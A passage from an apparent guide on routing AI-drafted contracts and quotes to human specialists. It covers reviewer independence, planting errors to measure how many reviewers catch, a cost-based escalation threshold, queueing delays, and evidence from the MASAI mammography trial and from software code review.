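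The seller should therefore save this step for commitments it can't withdraw. The step should also include a question that a careless reviewer can't answer with a click, such as "What would the seller owe after a $3 million data breach, and under which clauses?" To answer it, the lawyer has to trace the cap to the added sentence, which she could skip if the question were only "Have you reviewed the liability terms?" Once she has answered, the program can show her the AI's recommendation, and she can revise her answer if she missed something.

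A warning on doubtful advice may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. A green light could do harm when all the models make the same mistake.

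A second reviewer helps only if she catches errors the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of errors. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, both will miss 18%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the same point about doctors and AI models, and recommends checking whether they fail on the same cases.

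Experiments on pairs of people searching images for rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one in which two people working together found no more targets than one person. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which a second searcher helped and another in which it didn't. The seller has the best chance of getting independent errors if the second lawyer reads the contract without seeing the first one's conclusion.

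An AI can serve as the second reviewer, though the evidence for this is weak too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research papers with 145 planted errors, and they found only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the work roughly doubled the number they found. The models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, are old, so newer ones may do much better, but a clear instruction to verify is easy to add and worth including.

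### Choosing the specialist

The best reviewer is someone who could have answered the question without the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Even a senior finance director is a non-specialist on data protection clauses. The seller should route by question, splitting "is this contract acceptable?" into parts that different people can judge.

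Suppose the data-breach contract runs for five years and the customer demands a separate cap of $1 million for breaches. The contract is worth $300,000, which is above the $250,000 limit, so the finance director has to approve it. The proposed cap exceeds 36 months' fees, so the general counsel has to approve that. Both can use the same clauses and exposure figures, but each needs a separate question:

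- The general counsel decides whether the wording really limits breach losses to $1 million, and whether the seller should accept that risk in principle.
- The finance director decides whether the seller could pay $1 million, how much the insurance would cover, and whether $300,000 in fees justifies the risk.

If two reviewers share a single "approve" button, each may assume that the other has checked the insurance. They should record their answers separately, and the contract should go out only if both agree. If they disagree, it should wait for someone the seller has named in advance, such as the chief executive.

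Specialists' approvals should apply only to the version they read. If the general counsel later agrees to raise the cap to $2 million, the program should cancel the finance director's approval and ask her again.

Specialists also need to be able to refuse. A consultant in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* argues that companies should name the person responsible and let them object without penalty. A sales director whose bonus depends on closing deals is therefore a poor choice to judge large discounts alone. The same article warns that junior staff whose work is taken over by AI don't learn the processes well enough to resolve complex exceptions. To keep junior lawyers seeing ordinary contracts, the seller could have them read part of the audit sample, with a senior lawyer checking their conclusions.

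### Measuring whether a checkpoint works

The seller can directly measure how often specialists catch errors by planting some, as it does to test its automated checks. A program mixes the altered and unaltered copies of old contracts into the specialists' queue. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The seller can combine several months of results, as long as it also reports the rate for each kind of error. Otherwise, a high rate for discount errors could hide a low rate for liability errors.

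Planting errors can also make people more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 searches. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit grew with how often the planted target matched the real one. The seller should therefore vary the errors it plants, or its lawyers may improve mainly at finding the kinds it has already used. The measured catch rate may also overstate how well the checkpoint catches other kinds of real errors. Planting errors isn't necessarily better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

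Another measure is how often specialists change the AI's decisions. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording whether the expert overrode the AI and what correction she chose, along with separate scores for how well the output fits company policy and the evidence. The proposal has no results yet on whether these scores predict harm. A change also isn't necessarily an improvement, since a lawyer may rewrite a good clause to suit her taste. To check, the seller can give a second lawyer both versions in random order, without saying which is which, and ask whether either contains an error. The second lawyer should also review some drafts that the first approved unchanged, since those may contain errors the first lawyer missed.

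AWS recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when she responded, but the time between the two can overstate how long she spent reviewing because it includes anything else she did in between. The seller should also log when she opened the packet and whether she opened the contract. A 40-page contract that a lawyer approves in 20 seconds deserves a closer look. But as Jarmak notes, a fast review isn't necessarily negligent, and an expert may need only 20 seconds for a clause she knows well.

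The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it shows very little. The next table compares two review teams that each receive 100 drafts and reject four, all of which contain errors.

| Team | Wrong drafts received | Wrong drafts rejected | Approval rate | Wrong drafts approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, with good drafts | 4 | 4 | 96% | 0 |
| Careless, with poor drafts | 20 | 4 | 96% | 16 |

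A manager who sees only the 96% can't tell the careful team from the careless one. If the seller plants 20 similar errors in each team's queue, the careful team should catch nearly all of them and the careless one about four. The share each team catches, rather than an assumed 100%, is the figure to use when the seller works out what that team's reviews are worth.

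## What review costs and where that puts the threshold

Once the software seller has measured what share of errors its specialists catch, it can work out whether a review is worth the money. C. K. Chow solved a simpler version of this problem in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged character or reject it and leave it to a person. Under Chow's rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states as a theorem, the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from its own answer is at least the cost of rejecting.

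*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which rejecting costs a fifth as much as an error, so the machine should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the rule doesn't require an exact probability. The seller likewise only has to know which side of the threshold a draft falls on.

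### A version for reviewers who miss errors

Chow's rule takes no account of the errors that specialists miss. To include them, the seller needs four numbers:

- p is the probability that the draft is wrong.
- H is the loss if a wrong draft goes out.
- d is the share of wrong drafts that the specialist catches.
- c is the cost of one review.

If the seller releases the draft unread, its expected loss is p × H. If a specialist reads the draft first, the seller pays c and still loses H whenever the draft is wrong and she misses it. Review is the cheaper choice when:

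```
c + (1 - d) × p × H < p × H
which simplifies to   d × p × H > c
or                    p > c / (d × H)
```

Suppose a review costs $60 and specialists catch 80% of errors. The threshold on p is then $75 divided by the loss.

| Loss if the draft is wrong | Escalate if p is above | Roughly one draft in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 3.75% | 27 |
| $5,000 (a discount error) | 1.5% | 67 |
| $2 million (a liability) | 0.00375% | 27,000 |

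The last row amounts to "always escalate", because no score is accurate to that level. Even if the AI's stated confidence were reliable, a score of 99% would mean an error probability 267 times the threshold. To prove a rate that low, experts would have to check about 80,000 drafts, four years of the seller's releases, and find no errors. The seller therefore can't use a score for liability terms. It should release only contracts whose whole text matches one that a lawyer has approved, and escalate the rest.

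At the other extreme, an error that costs less than $75 isn't worth a review even when the draft is certain to be wrong.

In the seller's audit, one of 40 quotes and four of 40 contracts were wrong. Each wrong quote costs $600, and each wrong contract costs $9,000. By the formula, reviewing a quote prevents an expected loss of only $12 (0.8 × 2.5% × $600), so quotes should stay on the bounded path. Reviewing a contract prevents an expected loss of $720, so a lawyer should read all of these contracts, which adds five cases a day to the 20 that specialists already receive.

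The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $2,000. A seller that couldn't survive the larger loss should escalate even when the work qualifies for release under the formula.

### Delay and lost deals

A review can also harm a good draft. The customer has to wait, and the specialist may refuse a deal that the seller should have accepted. Let f be the share of good drafts that specialists wrongly refuse, and G the profit lost each time. The seller should now escalate when:

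```
d × p × H > c + cost of delay + (1 - p) × f × G
```

Suppose each working day of waiting costs $40 per draft, because a few customers lose interest, and the average decision takes a quarter of a day. Delay then costs $10 per draft. If specialists wrongly refuse 1% of good drafts and each lost deal would have earned $10,000, refusals cost another $100 per good draft, which is more than the specialist's time costs.

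| Loss if the draft is wrong | Threshold with review cost only | Threshold with delay and lost deals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 3.75% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| $2 million | 0.00375% | 0.011% |

The seller should therefore release more drafts with small possible losses, but it should still escalate the liability. If specialists wrongly refused 10% of good drafts, the threshold for a $5,000 error would rise to about 21%, so an overcautious reviewer can make most reviews a waste of money. This cost should include only deals that the seller loses. The sales director's counter-offer of 25% cost nothing, because the customer accepted it.

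### When the probability or the loss is uncertain

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, separate thresholds for different classes work better than a single threshold. This is another reason for the seller to calibrate quotes and contracts separately.

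If the loss is uncertain, the seller should use the average loss rather than the typical one. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong quotes cost $500, but one costs $200,000 because a large customer insists on the same price for all its subsidiaries. The average loss is then about $2,500. Counting only review costs, that puts the threshold at 3%, rather than the 15% implied by the typical loss of $500.

Errors can also be most likely where they are most expensive. Suppose half the drafts have a 1% chance of a $1,000 error and the other half have a 5% chance of a $9,000 error. The expected loss is $230 per draft, but multiplying the average probability by the average loss gives only $150. A seller that estimates p and H from separate records can easily miss the difference.

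An uncertain p is a reason to start with review. Suppose the seller launches a product, errors cost $5,000, and the AI's error rate on quotes for it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4.5%. The average of 2.5% is above the 1.5% threshold, so all of these quotes should go to a specialist at first. The reviews then provide evidence of the true rate. If it is 0.5%, each $60 review prevents only $20 of loss on average. With 20 such quotes a day, the seller therefore has an even chance of learning that it can save $800 a day by ending review.

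*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. For each confidence level, the algorithm uses the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far, so unfamiliar kinds of cases go to an expert until enough results have come in. Using the observed average instead can fail permanently, because after a few lucky answers the system releases such cases without review and gets no more judgments on them. The tests used maths and medical exam questions and assumed that experts are always right, which a company can't assume.

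### A queue with limited capacity

So far the cost of delay has been fixed, but it depends on how busy the specialists are. Suppose two specialists can decide 24 cases a day between them and receive 20. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model reviewers as a single queue. If cases arrive at random and review times vary a good deal (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution), the formula for waiting time reduces to a simple one:

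```
average days to a decision = 1 / (capacity per day - arrivals per day)
```

| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | A quarter of a day |
| 22 | Half a day |
| 23 | A full day |
| 24 | Grows without limit |

At 24 cases a day, the specialists seem to have exactly enough time, but they can't save the idle hours of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, so the backlog from busy periods never clears for good. Adding the five contracts a day from the audit would bring arrivals to 25, and the queue would grow by about one case a day.

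Each case also delays the ones behind it. In this model, an extra case adds a total of capacity ÷ (capacity − arrivals)² days of waiting, including its own. At $40 a day, escalating one more draft adds 1.5 days and $60 in delay costs when 20 cases arrive each day, but 24 days and $960 when 23 arrive. That increase raises the threshold for a $5,000 error from 5.4% to 27%, while the threshold for a $2 million liability is still only 0.07%. When specialists are busy, the seller should stop sending them cases where an error would cost little and keep sending those where it would cost a lot.

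Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy sends a case to an expert when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra congestion, so the threshold depends on the backlog. In their tests, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts couldn't finish each question before the next arrived, and no difference when they could.

An unpleasant consequence of a moving threshold is that overloaded reviewers who behave rationally will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each one they check, as Bartolucci and Vivo show. Their argument assumes a fixed number of reviewers, but a company can hire more.

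At 12 reviews a day and $60 each, a third specialist costs the seller $720 a day. With 20 arrivals a day, an average of five cases are waiting or under review. The delay costs $200 a day, so hiring her would cost more than it could save. With 23 arrivals, the average rises to 23 cases and the delay costs $920 a day. A third specialist would cut that to about $70, saving about $850, which is more than she costs. If the five contracts also go to review, those reviews alone prevent $3,600 of expected loss a day, five times her cost.

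The seller can also reduce demand for review. Naito would put a cost on bulk submissions, which he compares to a congestion charge. Many salespeople would take an immediate quote at 20% off rather than wait two days for a decision on 32%.

### When errors come back as work

Errors that escape review often return to the same specialists as disputes and corrections. Bartolucci and Vivo call the result a "variance wedge", in which AI reduces the average time people spend on a task but increases the time tasks wait. In their formula, waiting time depends on the average of the squared task times, so a few very long tasks increase it a lot.

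Suppose one specialist receives 14 contracts a day and drafts each by hand in 30 minutes. Then an AI takes over the drafting. She now spends ten minutes reviewing each contract, but one in 20 comes back later and takes six hours to repair.

| Method | Average time per contract | Average wait before she starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 30 minutes | 1.75 hours |
| AI draft with review | 28 minutes | 9.2 hours |

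A report on the ten-minute reviews would describe the AI as three times as fast. The seller should include repair time in H and value it by the delay it causes everyone else in the queue as well as by the specialist's hourly rate.

### Which case to review first

When there isn't time to review everything, the seller should rank cases by the expected loss that a review prevents per minute:

```
priority = d × p × H / minutes of review
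```

If the specialists read a case with a low ratio while one with a higher ratio goes out unread, moving their time to the second case would prevent more loss in the same number of minutes. The seller can repeat that swap until no unread case has a higher ratio than one the specialists read. The next table ranks four drafts by this ratio, with d at 0.8 throughout.

| Draft | p | H | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
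| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with a changed liability definition | 5% | $2 million | 90 | $889 |
| Quote with an unusual bundle discount | 20% | $5,000 | 10 | $80 |
| Contract with odd payment dates | 30% | $2,000 | 40 | $12 |
| Order with a doubtful reference number | 50% | $100 | 5 | $8 |

Ranking the drafts by their probability of error, as a confidence score does, would put them in exactly the opposite order.

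This rule is for drafts that will go out at a deadline whether or not anyone has read them. If the seller holds every escalated draft until somebody decides, a dangerous contract does no harm while it waits, and only the cost of delay matters. Reviewing case A before case B makes B wait for as long as A takes, so the cost is A's review time multiplied by B's cost of delay per minute. The reviewer should therefore start with the case that has the higher cost of delay relative to its review time. A quote that takes ten minutes to review and loses $40 a day should go ahead of a contract that takes 90 minutes and loses $80 a day.

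Neither ranking works well if people can influence the inputs. A salesperson may exaggerate a deal's urgency to move it up the queue, much as salespeople price deals just under a written limit. A lawyer can raise her loss prevented per minute by reading faster, but she will probably catch fewer errors.

### Oversight costs at banks and a software company

The $60 review in these examples is invented, and published figures on real review costs are scarce. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, from mid-2026, estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that does customer service in banking. Tokens, the text the model reads and writes, make up 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by about 11%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by about 36%. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning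 the work so that there are fewer exceptions and reviews are simpler.

The consulting firm doesn't explain how it arrived at these shares, which leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure. It notes that generating code uses far more tokens. For opening bank accounts, it expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs and estimates that the total cost per customer can fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. So a process may be much cheaper than before even if people account for most of its variable costs.

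*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

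| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at about half. So reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving it without comment, and the company increasingly let changes through without a reviewer.

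The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which could mean that the missing reviews had prevented few failures and dropping them was sensible. But reversals capture only problems that somebody notices quickly, and He and colleagues caution that they miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. At this company, the threshold seems to have moved largely because of workload.

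Public code shows a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

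### A threshold tested in breast screening

Unlike these studies, a Swedish mammography trial called MASAI tested a review threshold by comparing outcomes between randomised groups. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the other, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. A second cut-off, at 9.8, flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

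The threshold of 10 had support from studies of past examinations, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers detected by screening were in this group. Lång and colleagues also cite an estimate that reading every image twice finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Concentrating second readings on the riskiest images follows the same logic as the cost formula.

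*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening finds nothing and before the next is due.

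| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings. It had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the standard group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, the highest ratio the trial had set as acceptable, so the trial shows that the AI-supported method isn't much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

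The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the threshold, because radiologists in the AI group saw the risk scores and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues showed them the scores to make them more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was rare. The radiologists still used their own judgment and called back only 38.9% of the women whose images the AI had flagged as riskiest.

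MASAI routed images rather than AI-written work, and a person read every image. The equivalent for the seller would be to have one lawyer read every contract and a second lawyer read the riskiest ones. The trial is good evidence for using a score to allocate second reviews, but it doesn't show that any output can safely go without a first review.

It also shows that a threshold may not send the expected number of cases to review. The AI's developers had calibrated the score so that about 10% of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2% did in the trial. Updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of an AI system on past mammograms and found that the older one gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%. The tests that the seller reruns after updating its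 verifier should therefore also show how many drafts the old threshold now sends to specialists.
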